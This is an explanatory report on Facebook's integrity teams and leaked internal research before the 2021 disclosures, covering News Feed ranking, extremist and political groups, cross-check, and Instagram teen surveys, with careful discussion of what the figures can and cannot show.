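# Facebook's integrity teams and internal harm research before the 2021 disclosures, and what they suggest for AI developers

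## How Facebook ranked posts and who inside studied the harm

Facebook, the company that runs the social network of the same name and owns Instagram and WhatsApp, renamed itself Meta in October 2021. After the 2016 US presidential election, it hired engineers, data scientists and social scientists to study and reduce the harm its products did. These groups, called integrity teams, worked on false news, hate speech, spam and election manipulation. Some of their findings were awkward for the company because a change that made the site safer could also make people use it less or anger politicians whose goodwill the company wanted. Outsiders know about this work mostly because employees leaked it, above all Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied thousands of pages before she left in May 2021.

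OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies building the most capable AI models also pay staff to look for dangers in products they plan to sell. People who worry about AI often cite Facebook because few firms have had as much of this work exposed. Whether the comparison holds depends on details such as how Facebook's product worked.

### How News Feed chose what people saw

Facebook's News Feed is a scrolling list of posts from friends, groups and pages. Software ranks the posts because there are far more than anyone will read. Mosseri (2018), writing for the company in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, described four elements of this ranking, which are the inventory of available posts, signals about them, predictions of what the person will do, and a relevancy score. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), also writing for the company, gave a fuller account in *How Does News Feed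 Predict What You Want to See?*

By their account, the system first gathers every post shared with a person since their last login, along with older posts that they never saw or that friends have since begun to discuss. This produces more than a thousand candidate posts per person for over two billion people. Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the person is to like, comment on or share each one. Integrity checks run on every post, a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500, and heavier models score each remaining post. A final pass mixes the types of post so that nobody gets one video after another.

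The score folds the separate predictions into one number. In outline it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that the person will take a particular action on the post, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. If comments count for much more than likes, a post that starts an argument can outrank a photograph that everybody likes and nobody discusses. Lada and colleagues wrote that Facebook decided which actions should count by asking people in surveys whether a post had been worth their time. From 2018 the company built the weights around "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a measure that assigned points to comments, reactions and shares.

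Facebook charged its users nothing and sold advertisers access to their attention, so more visits meant more advertisements to sell. The company measured engagement, its general term for time spent, likes, comments and shares. Engagement had guided product design for years, according to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020). Relying on engagement also gave more active users more influence. Jeff Horwitz, one of the two reporters, later said in *Broken Code*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), that someone who writes a hundred comments in an hour has a hundred times the influence of someone who writes one.

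It is harder to establish how far engagement governed people's careers. A written question to Facebook in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record (2021) cited a claim that the company judged teams by sessions (the number of times people open the app) and by growth in weekly users. Asked to list its metrics, the company began its answer by saying that goals and incentives served "building the best app over the long term". Its motto was that it makes money to build better services, not the reverse. Horwitz's book gives the opposite account. According to Lawfare's summary, top management usually rolled back safety measures after short periods so that engagement and revenue would not suffer for long.

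A departing data scientist put the conflict into a formula in December 2020, in one of several internal posts that leaked together with *Political Influences on Content Policy*. Suppose, the author wrote, that a team's goal is

engagement − β × prevalence

where prevalence means how much of what people see is harmful, and β is the price the company puts on it. With β at 2, a ranking change that cuts prevalence by one unit is worth making if it costs less than two units of engagement. The formula was a simplification offered for the sake of an argument about ranking, and no one should take it for company policy. It is still a useful way to read the disputes that follow. Some of them were about β. In others the parties could not agree on the measurement of prevalence, or were really arguing about something the formula leaves out, such as how a political party would react.

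### What integrity teams did, and who they answered to

An integrity team had roughly four kinds of tool. It could detect harmful posts, usually with a classifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that a post is, say, hate speech. It could have a post removed if it broke a written rule. It could demote a post, lowering its score so that fewer people saw it. Or it could push to redesign the feature that spread harmful posts, for instance by limiting how many group invitations a user could send in a day. Demotion and redesign affected much more content than removal, which applied only to posts that broke the rules. They also reduced engagement more, so most of the disputes inside the company were over those two.

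Horwitz and Seetharaman date the integrity teams to 2017 and describe them as embedded around the company, so that the people studying News Feed sat close to the people building it. A separate task force called Common Ground worked on political polarisation. Chris Cox, then chief product officer, championed both. In Hendrix's interview, Horwitz said the company hired a sizable number of people for integrity work after the 2016 election, then sharply increased hiring in response to two scandals: Russian interference in that election, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained the data of tens of millions of users. The scandals had lowered an internal measure called "Cares About You", and for a while, he said, integrity work had effectively unlimited resources. If he is right, the company built up much of its capacity to study harm to repair its reputation,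 which may help explain why support for that work could fade.

Facebook's researchers could run experiments that no university could. In Horwitz's example, a data scientist could test a hypothesis on 50,000 people by setting aside a tenth of a percent of the users in one country.

Civic Integrity, which worked on elections and political life, was the best known of these teams. The Integrity Institute's *Meet Our Founders* credits Samidh Chakrabarti with founding and leading it. Instagram's own researchers, who worked in a different part of the company, asked teenagers how the app affected their well-being.

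Product teams wanted features that people would use, and the growth team wanted more people using them. Facebook formed the growth team in 2007 to win new users and keep them coming back, according to the Financial Times article *How Facebook grew too big to handle*. Growth and integrity staff could work against each other without knowing it. Horwitz told Hendrix that until late 2019, the company lacked working hate-speech classifiers to check whether a growth experiment was making things worse. Staff then discovered that six months of growth work had been undoing their improvements to ranking.

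The public policy team, led by Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, handled relations with governments and also had a say over the product. The people who wrote and enforced Facebook's content rules also answered to Kaplan, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook staff complained for years about their lobbyists' power*, and his staff sat in on reviews of significant changes to News Feed. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that every significant integrity change to ranking needed approval from public policy, legal, marketing and public relations, as well as from engineering managers. Kaplan told the reporters he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set it up, said it addressed a reasonable concern that engineers would let their politics shape the platform.

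When the departments could not agree, Shepard said, they presented the competing views to Zuckerberg. He was chief executive and chairman, and a special class of stock gave him a majority of the shareholder votes. Because he was the one person who could always act on a finding, the chain of responsibility was shorter than at most large companies.

### From the 2016 election to the disclosures

- November 2016: Donald Trump wins the US presidency, and some Facebook employees begin to ask what part their platform played.
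- 2017: Facebook creates its integrity teams and the Common Ground task force.
- January 2018: Facebook announces that News Feed will favour meaningful social interactions.
- March 2018: The Cambridge Analytica scandal breaks.
- May 2018: The company regroups its products into three divisions and puts Cox over the apps, as Fortune (2018) reported.
- September 2018: Managers reorganising News Feed tell staff that priorities are moving from "societal good to individual value".
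- March 2019: Cox leaves, and integrity staff lose their most senior advocate. He returns in 2020.
- June 2019: Haugen joins Facebook to work on civic misinformation.
- May 2020: The Wall Street Journal publishes its investigation of the polarisation research.
- November 2020: Facebook goes into the US election with temporary emergency changes to ranking and features, known as break-glass measures.
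- December 2020: Facebook breaks up Civic Integrity and moves its roughly 300 people into a larger organisation under Guy Rosen, a vice president, according to memos seen by Alex Heath of The Information.
- 6 January 2021: A crowd of Trump's supporters storms the US Capitol.
- May 2021: Haugen leaves the company.
- 13 September 2021: The Wall Street Journal begins the Facebook Files.
- October 2021: Haugen gives her name on television and testifies to the Senate. Other outlets publish the Facebook Papers, and the company renames itself Meta.

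### How the documents came out

Leaks from Facebook began before Haugen. The Journal's May 2020 article drew on internal slides and on people who knew the work. Haugen's disclosure was larger, at 22,000 pages according to WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023).

Most of the disclosed material came from Workplace, the internal version of Facebook on which staff posted research and argued about it in the comments. Haugen's legal team told the Washington Post that she browsed the network and photographed her screen with her phone. The lawyers added that most, if not all, of the documents had been open to a large part of the workforce. Business Report published the Post's explainer as *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021). This wide access makes the evidence more credible, because staff were writing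 for colleagues who could check and contradict them. It also means that the most closely held papers, such as legal memos to the board, are probably missing.

The Facebook Files and the Facebook Papers are two rounds of reporting on largely the same documents. The Journal had them first and called its series the Files. In October 2021 Haugen offered redacted copies to journalists from 17 other US outlets, and a parallel group in Europe also worked from them. According to *Inside the big Facebook leak*, a syndicated New York Times column in Deccan Herald, the Journal suggested that everybody keep its title, a Times reporter objected that this would be free advertising, and most of the outlets settled on "Papers". Horwitz had unredacted pages, unlike the consortium, and could call the people who had done the research. The Washington Post, however, said in an article carried by The Philadelphia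 Inquirer (2021) that it had obtained further documents and interviewed dozens of current and former employees.

Anyone can now read much of the collection. Gizmodo journalists Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 documents in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* and have published many of them in batches. Harvard's FBarchive, open since October 2023, was built from an anonymous delivery of about 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, according to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*.

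Haugen chose which documents to copy. In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, a public conversation transcribed by Hendrix (2022), she said she contacted Horwitz on the day the company dissolved her team, Civic Integrity. Much of what she copied came from outside her field, including Instagram. She had to rush to collect what she could in the last three weeks before she left, because she had moved to Puerto Rico and learned that company rules did not let her work from there. Horwitz could not ask her for particular files, but his questions steered her towards what the public would care about, and he said he had been pushing her.

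John Pinette, Facebook's vice-president of communications, objected in a tweet quoted by The Logic that a "curated selection" from millions of documents "can in no way be used to draw fair conclusions about us". He was partly right. Nobody can work out from these documents what share of integrity proposals the company accepted, because someone looking for failures had less reason to photograph the successes. But the documents can still prove that particular things happened, such as an experiment whose result is recorded in a research note, however many other notes Haugen left behind.

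A document's value as evidence also depends on its type. The collection includes presentations, studies, strategy memos and discussion threads. In Gizmodo's list, some titles begin with "[LAUNCH]", the label for a change going live, while others are only questions, such as "Should We Reduce the MSI Weight of Sticker Comments?" News stories have sometimes quoted an employee's comment as though the company had said it. *Political Influences on Content Policy* shows the risk of this. It argued that the policy team routinely protected powerful politicians, and gave examples with links. One colleague replied that the post ignored freedom of expression, and the author conceded that the argument was perhaps not "fully-coherent". The post is good evidence of what an informed employee believed, and its links can help trace actual decisions, but the post itself does not record one.

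Court cases have since become a third source of evidence, after the early leaks and Haugen's copies. A court can compel a company to hand over messages that no employee would have dared to photograph, and witnesses testify under oath. But plaintiffs quote the lines that help their case, often without the rest of the exchange, and the claims in a complaint are unproven until a court has tested them.

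Because the material is uneven, it helps to ask the same questions about every episode. Did anyone measure the harm, and how well? Did the result reach someone with the power to act, and what did that person do? Did the company tell the public or its regulators? Was the team that produced the finding still there afterwards? A research note can be enough to answer the first question, but seldom the others. A launch notice shows that something changed, but not who had objected. The internal record is strongest on measurement, particularly where Facebook's analysts used the company's own logs of what people had seen, joined and shared.

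## Internal data analyses of groups, politics and rule enforcement

### Extremist groups in Germany

The earliest of these analyses to become public is a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist on Facebook's research staff, which Horwitz and Seetharaman obtained. It predates the company's integrity teams. Lee studied large German political groups on Facebook, forums that any user can set up, and found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. These groups were full of racist, conspiracy-minded and pro-Russian posts, and a small set of hyperactive users had outsize influence in them. Most were private or secret, so an outsider could hardly have done the study.

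Lee also found that Facebook's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups, mostly through two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". The presentation concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem."

The 64% is the share of people joining extremist groups who came through Facebook's recommendations, though people often quote it as a measure of how much extremism Facebook caused. Some of those people would have found the same group through a search or a friend. If half would have, recommendations caused 32% of the joins, but the count can't be used to check that assumption. The Journal's account also gives no figure for ordinary groups. If 64% of the people joining gardening groups came through recommendations too, the software wasn't favoring extremist groups. Facebook could have answered both questions by withholding recommendations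 from a random set of users and comparing the groups they joined with those other users joined.

The label "extremist" is also hard to interpret. It covered both racist abuse and sympathy for Russia, and the Journal did not report how Lee defined it or how much such content a group needed before it counted. A looser definition would raise the one-third figure. Even on a cautious reading, though, Facebook could have stopped recommending these groups without deleting them.

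Facebook declined to tell the reporters how it had dealt with the problem. A spokeswoman said it had "learned a lot since 2016" and had since built a robust integrity team. Zuckerberg had said in February 2020 that the company tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarising. *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul* (Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook went further after the article appeared in May and said it had fixed the recommendation problems.

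### American political groups before the 2020 election

Facebook redesigned its app around groups in 2019. In August 2020, its data scientists reported to executives on the 100 most active "civic" groups in the United States, which covered politics and related issues. They considered roughly 70% of these groups unfit to recommend because of problems such as hate, misinformation, bullying and harassment.

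One of the groups, with 58,000 members, had "enthusiastic calls for violence every day". Another presented itself as a Trump fan club, but "financially motivated Albanians" ran it and directed a million views a day to false news and other provocative material. Some administrators taught members to evade the automated filters, for instance by putting the most offensive material in comments. Most of the groups leaned right, though "Suburban Housewives Against Trump" also ranked near the top. Content from the top ten groups drew 93 million views in one week.

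The 70% figure applies only to the busiest groups. A group with thousands of posts a day has far more chances to collect violations than one with ten, so choosing groups by activity raises the share found unfit to recommend. A group could also be unfit to recommend without being bad enough to remove, and by the end of January 2021 Facebook had dissolved 40 of the 100. Still, the busiest groups were a sensible sample for the executives' decision because their content spread so widely.

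The researchers asked for measures that would slow the growth of groups long enough for staff to deal with violations. Horwitz reported that the public policy team balked at acting against prominent conservative groups, while managers elsewhere asked how the restrictions would affect growth. Integrity staff began sending Rosen and other executives daily analyses of obvious violations that the company's methods had missed. Before the election, Facebook banned some of the worst groups and stopped recommending civic ones. It also capped invitations, stopped previews of group content for non-members, and froze comment threads that repeatedly set off its filters for hate speech and violence. It intended these rules to be temporary and announced few of them. The researchers had also proposed making administrators approve more posts in groups with a record of violations, but Facebook did not fully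 adopt this until after the Capitol riot.

The cap on invitations shows that such measures can slow growth. VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* quotes an internal report that Haugen's lawyers cited in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. QAnon is a conspiracy theory in which Trump is fighting a secret ring of powerful child abusers. One member of the QAnon community had sent more than 377,000 group invitations in under five months, about 2,500 a day. Facebook limited everybody to 100 a day before the election, then dropped the limit because of a "significant regression on Group growth". Horwitz found daily limits in force at the end of January 2021, so the company had either restored a cap after the riot or not yet lifted the original one.

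The pause in recommendations also gave some rough evidence on Lee's question. A group called "Stop the Steal", which organised protests against the election result, reached 361,000 members in less than 24 hours without any promotion from Facebook's algorithms. Facebook took it down on 5 November. Groups can evidently grow very fast without recommendations when their subject is already being argued about across the country. An obscure German forum in 2016 had no such publicity and may have depended much more on recommendations.

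After the riot, Facebook made the ban on recommending civic groups permanent, though it had trouble keeping that promise. In October 2021 a spokesman said the ban was still in place, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Rosen told Horwitz that the stricter rules were not an admission that the old ones had been too loose. He said anyone looking at groups several years earlier "might not have seen the same set of behaviors". His claim is hard to reconcile with the German presentation, in which Lee had already described extremist content, hyperactive users and growth through recommendations.

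### Two test accounts

Researchers also tried to see the recommendations as a new user would. In July 2019, for a study called "Carol's Journey to QAnon", one of them studied an account for Carol Smith, a fictional 41-year-old woman in North Carolina. The Philadelphia Inquirer described her as a strong conservative but not an extremist, and said she liked Fox News, Christianity, Melania Trump and groups that made fun of liberals. According to VICE, page recommendations shifted towards polarising content within a day and conspiracy content within two days. The first QAnon recommendation appeared in less than a week.

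An employee had run a similar test in India that February (Frenkel and Alba, 2021, *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech*). The employee used an account for an invented resident of Kerala, a southern state, and for three weeks followed every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or explore a page. The feed soon filled with hate speech, false news and celebrations of violence. The employee wrote that they had seen more images of dead people in those three weeks than in their whole life.

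But the three weeks were unusual because a militant attack in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers and brought India close to war with Pakistan. Much of the worst material concerned the attack and India's response. *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India* (Saaliq and Pathi, 2021) reports that the employee acknowledged the period was unrepresentative and concluded more narrowly that such content could take over a feed during a major crisis. In the note, the employee also pointed to "blind spots" in local-language content.

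The larger limitation is that hardly anybody accepts every suggestion Facebook makes. An account that does gives the software a stronger signal at each step, which shapes the next suggestions. Suppose a conspiracy group is five suggestions away and a real person has a one-in-ten chance of accepting each. Only one person in 100,000 would reach the group. These numbers are invented, and real suggestions adapt to the user, but the example illustrates why a test account can establish that a route exists without establishing how many people take it. A company with over two billion users should still care, because one in 100,000 of them is more than 20,000 people.

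Facebook made roughly this objection itself. According to The Markup, it replied that Carol was a hypothetical user and listed changes that it said had followed. It told Saaliq and Pathi that the Indian test had "inspired deeper, more rigorous analysis" of its recommendations and contributed to product changes. There is some support for the claim about deeper analysis. The list of leaked documents that Cameron and colleagues published includes a paper on Drebbel, a system for measuring whether users fall into such "rabbit holes", which is the kind of follow-up the Carol test needed.

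### What political parties told Facebook

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported European political parties' complaints about the 2018 change to News Feed ranking, which favoured meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, quoted a passage from the report that later became famous. In it, the social media managers of one unnamed Polish party estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80%, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They claimed to try to avoid such attacks, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints, and some in Europe said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

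In a Washington Post report from Warsaw carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), both Law and Justice, then in government, and Civic Platform, the main opposition, blamed social media for deepening Poland's divisions. Mainstream parties in several countries told the researchers that rewarding attacks had given radical parties too much influence.

A party whose tone has turned nasty has reason to blame an algorithm whether or not the algorithm is responsible, because doing so excuses the tone and puts pressure on the company to restore the party's reach. The 80% was also the managers' own estimate, and no published count supports it.

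Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, counted posts for the Post, and the results only partly support the parties' account. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. So the incentive the parties described probably existed. But the two biggest parties did not both respond by turning negative. Civic Platform's posts had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and posts on the main Law and Justice page became more positive after 2018. Batorski covered only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere.

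The best support for the parties' complaints may come from Confederation, a far-right Polish party that had no complaint of its own. It had more Facebook followers than any other Polish party but only 11 seats in parliament. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran its social media, called the system a "hate algorithm", said his party was good with emotional messages, and credited Facebook with 70% of its success. Although he may have been boasting about his own work, he had no loss of reach to excuse.

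In Spain, the security firm Constella Intelligence measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on public political pages over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017 and included Facebook's 2018 ranking change, so the count can't show how much either contributed. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* described a 2022 study of local parties in the United States. Total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought the ranking change was a possible cause but said it was difficult to be sure.

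Facebook's spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." She argued that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook was popular, and that it was not. Her argument was reasonable, but it did not address the parties' complaint, which was about the posts the system rewarded. Facebook's own researchers took that complaint seriously enough to propose changes. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the company kept the feedback to itself and called its silence "startling".

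### How much the automated systems removed

Facebook's users post billions of items a day, and the company relied heavily on classifiers to moderate them. The Wall Street Journal reported in the Facebook Files that in 2019 the company cut the time human reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and relied more on software. But Facebook's own engineers and researchers estimated that the software removed only about 0.6% of the content that violated its policies on violence and incitement. Employees also said the systems had trouble recognising videos of car crashes and cockfights, or hate speech in foreign languages.

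An estimate like this takes the form

removal rate = violating posts removed ÷ (violating posts removed + violating posts missed)

Facebook knew how many posts it had removed but could only estimate how many it had missed. The usual method is to have people label a sample of posts and scale up the result. Violent content is rare, so the sample will contain few examples and the estimate will depend heavily on how the labellers interpret the rules. But 0.6% is so low that the true rate would still be low even with considerable labelling error. Suppose the software was estimated to have removed 6,000 of a million violating posts. If half of the posts counted as missed did not actually break the rules, the true rate would still be only about 1.2%.

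In public, Facebook preferred to report prevalence, measured as a share of all views, and by that measure things were improving. The company told Saaliq and Pathi that better detection had "reduced the amount of hate speech that people see by half" in 2021.

Both figures could be right, since one was for violence and incitement and the other for hate speech. A company can also lower prevalence while most violating posts stay up, either by demoting posts or by catching the few that would have spread furthest. Prevalence is arguably the better guide to what the average user experiences, but on a network this size it could halve worldwide without any improvement for people whose language no classifier could process.

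### Cross-check

Under a programme called cross-check, or XCheck, when Facebook's systems or reviewers judged that a listed user's post broke the rules, the company left it up while other staff reviewed it again. The list had grown to at least 5.8 million users in 2020, according to a passage from the Journal that Election Law Blog reproduces. An internal review in 2019 had called the favouritism "not publicly defensible", and Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes the review further: "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

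According to NDTV, Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the programme was no secret because the company had described it in 2018. Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, wrote in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it existed to prevent mistaken removals, for example of posts by journalists reporting on violence.

Facebook had told the Oversight Board, an outside panel that it set up and funds to review its content decisions, that cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions. The Board rebuked the company for not being forthcoming, according to Hou (2021), in *Facebook oversight board rebukes company over VIP program*. The number was perhaps small as a share of all decisions, but it may still have been large in absolute terms. Facebook later told the Board that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and that about 0.01%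 of the content it flagged went through cross-check to its most specialised reviewers. If the two figures count the same thing, that is about 10,000 posts a day.

Most of what outsiders know about how cross-check worked comes from the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022. It draws largely on figures from Meta and describes the system after the company had begun to reform it. A listed user's post could go through five reviews before Meta acted. A decision took more than five days on average and about 12 days for posts from the United States, and one post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views soon after they are published. In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of a woman who had accused him of rape, and they drew 56 million views before Facebook removed them. Meta blamed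 the delay on a backlog. It also admitted that it had not disabled his account, which was the normal penalty.

The 5.8 million figure is a count of protected accounts, so it can't be used to work out how many of their owners ever broke a rule or how many violating posts stayed up as a result. Meta's own evidence that the programme worked was the "overturn rate", the share of flagged posts that further review cleared, which ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. A high rate might mean that cross-check was correctly clearing posts that had been wrongly flagged. It might also mean that reviewers, who had more discretion than ordinary moderators, were lenient with important people. Meta could distinguish these explanations only by checking whether the final decisions were correct, and the Board received no evidence that it did so.

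Meta's position has some merit. In late 2021 it added a second track, open to all users, that chose posts mainly by their content, and reviewers there cleared 70% to 80% of the posts they saw. Ordinary moderation was evidently making many mistakes, at least among the posts that Meta's software selected for a second look. But Meta guaranteed the extra review only to accounts on its lists. It chose those accounts partly by how much revenue they brought in and partly by how senior an executive would have to handle the complaint if Meta made a mistake.

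The Board made 32 recommendations. According to an update to Clegg's post, Meta said in March 2023 that it would adopt 11 in full and 15 in part. It rejected five and was still studying one. Meta still uses the protected lists, but since April 2024 it has called that part of the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

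## Internal surveys of teenagers on Instagram

Activity logs can show that a girl looked at forty fashion posts in an evening, but not how she felt afterwards. To find out how users felt, Instagram's researchers ran focus groups, diary studies and surveys between 2019 and 2021, many of them with teenagers. The results became widely known in September 2021, when Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) reported them in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, part of the Facebook Files.

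The studies differed enormously in size. A Harvard working paper, *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), and a campaign group's summary, Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, give these details of the main ones:

| Study | Date | Who took part | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen Mental Health Deep Dive | October 2019 | 40 teenagers in focus groups, 8 of them in follow-up calls; about 2,500 in an online survey | US, UK |
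| Hard Life Moments | November 2019 | 22,410 users aged 13 to over 65 | US, Japan, Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey, India |
| Teen Girls Body Image and Social Comparison | March 2020 | 15 people in focus groups; 10 diary-keepers, 7 of them also interviewed | US |
| Sizing negative social comparison | April 2020 | 36,000 teenagers | US, UK, India |
| Social comparison: topics, celebrities, like counts, selfies | January 2021 | About 100,000 users, 15,000 of them surveyed twice | Nine countries |
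| Appearance-based social comparison | February 2021 | 50,590 users | Ten countries |

### What the small studies found

For the Deep Dive's focus groups, the researchers mostly recruited teenagers who had trouble with body image, self-esteem, low mood or loneliness. One slide reported that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and that this reaction was "unprompted and consistent across all groups". But when Facebook later published the deck with annotations, it quoted the script for these sessions, which included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. The teenagers may have raised the subject before moderators asked about it, but with that question in the script, "unprompted" is a questionable description.

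The online survey was less leading. Teenagers ticked the experiences they had had in the past month from a list that included "Feeling like you're not attractive", then said whether any of them had started on Instagram. About one in five teenagers said the app made them feel worse about themselves, and British girls were the most negative. But more teenagers thought it did them good. In the American sample, 346 said Instagram made them feel better about their lives and 137 said it made them feel worse.

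The March 2020 study dealt only with appearance. Its focus groups consisted of girls and young women aged 13 to 21 who already had a poor body image. They said that comparing themselves with others was worse on Instagram than on TikTok, which they associated with dancing and fun, or on Snapchat, where joke filters kept attention on the face. The researchers wrote that "aspects of Instagram exacerbate each other to create a perfect storm." Focus groups like these are useful for learning how an app might hurt someone, but they are a poor way to measure how often it does.

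### "One in three teen girls"

"We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls" was a slide title in Hard Life Moments. The previous slide was titled "Instagram is more likely to make things better than worse".

The annotations in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explain how the researchers measured Instagram's effect on users' problems. Each user answered yes-or-no questions about six experiences, drawn at random from a list of 22. The questions covered the past 30 days and life in general, and didn't mention Instagram. If a user said yes to any of them, the software picked one of those experiences for follow-up questions, including what effect Instagram had had on the problem, with five possible answers from "a lot better" to "a lot worse".

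Only girls who had just reported a body image problem answered the question behind the slide. Pratiti Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, reported in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that 22% of these girls said Instagram had made the problem better and 45.5% said it had made no difference. That leaves 32.5% who said it had made the problem worse.

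To turn this into a share of all teenage girls, it has to be multiplied by the share who had the problem at all:

share of all girls = share with body image problems × share of those who say "worse"

If half of 1,000 girls have body image problems, about 162 of those 500 would say Instagram made things worse, 110 would say it made them better, and 228 would say it made no difference. The 162 are 16% of all 1,000 girls, or about one in six. The figure of half is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because Fairplay's summary lists body image among the problems that over half of users of all ages had experienced. If 70% of girls had the problem, the share would be 23%, and the slide's title would be literally true only if every girl had it.

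The other famous figure, from a March 2020 presentation, is that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. A study with 15 focus-group participants and 10 diary-keepers can't have produced that percentage. It is very probably the 32.5% again, in which case the two lines that people often quote as separate findings are one finding. This wording at least includes the condition that the girls already felt bad about their bodies. Wells and colleagues also included it, describing the one-in-three slide as a summary of research on girls "who experience the issues", although a hurried reader could miss it. According to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, the letter that accompanied Haugen's disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission stated that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram say the app makes thoughts of suicide and self-injury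 worse. By Raychoudhury's figures, that is roughly the share among girls who already had such thoughts, a condition the letter omitted.

The sample was also small, with fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answering the body image question. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 40%. This sample was not random, because a girl whose only problem was body image was certain to get the follow-up question about it, while a girl with four problems might be asked about any one of them. If girls with many problems were the most likely to blame Instagram, the survey understated the figure.

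### Facebook's reply

Raychoudhury published her post on 26 September 2021, and three days later the company released the two 2019 decks with a note on almost every slide. In the post, she argued that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers and that none of it measured cause and effect. On 11 of the 12 issues on the slide, she wrote, girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram helped than to say it hurt. Among girls who had felt lonely, 51% said it made things better and 13% said it made things worse.

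The point about 40 teenagers is fair for the focus groups, and the "unprompted" slide deserved it. It doesn't apply to the surveys, and the two decks that Facebook annotated left out the largest of them. In the February 2021 survey of 50,590 people, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. That question went to girls in general, whether or not they had already reported a problem. It is better evidence than the famous slide, and the number is higher. (In the same survey, 23% of all users said they often or always saw posts that made them feel better about their bodies.)

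Facebook was also right that the surveys did not establish causation. The psychologist Marsden (2021), in *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms*, called them opinion polls and said they were no evidence of what Instagram does to teenagers' mental health. A girl may blame the app for unhappiness that began at school. The Deep Dive partly supports this concern, because teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives took a more negative view of the effect of nearly everything, including their classmates. But the surveys could also miss harm, since people can fail to notice slow changes in themselves. They also reached only current Instagram users, which left out anyone who had quit because the app made them unhappy.

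The same objection applies to the 11 issues. If a girl can't tell whether Instagram worsened her body image, she can't tell whether it eased her loneliness either. Facebook's annotators wrote that the positive answers were not causal and "should not be over-interpreted", but Raychoudhury put them at the top of her post. Some of these results came from very few people. She cited the 38% of girls with suicidal thoughts who said Instagram had helped, but fewer than 200 people of all ages answered the follow-up about the severity of those thoughts, and only a few dozen of them may have been teenage girls. The result for body image, the one issue she conceded, is also uncertain. "Worse" answers exceeded "better" answers by 10.5 points, but with fewer than 150 answers, the margin of error on that gap is nearly 12.

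Only an experiment could settle the matter, such as one where some people stop using the app. Facebook ran one in 2020 called Project Mercury, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). Raychoudhury did not mention it.

The Journal had reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram. Facebook answered that the researchers had roughly doubled these percentages by leaving out everyone who said none of their troubles began on Instagram. It said the true count was 16 respondents, or about 1% of everyone surveyed, though 16 of the 2,605 teenagers in the unweighted sample is closer to 0.6%. Wells and colleagues reported that about 22 million American teenagers opened Instagram each day, and 0.6% of 22 million is more than 130,000. Sixteen answers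 from a sample that wasn't random can't support a national estimate, but the calculation shows why "about 1%" is not reassuring by itself, and why a majority who feel better does not cancel out a minority who feel worse.

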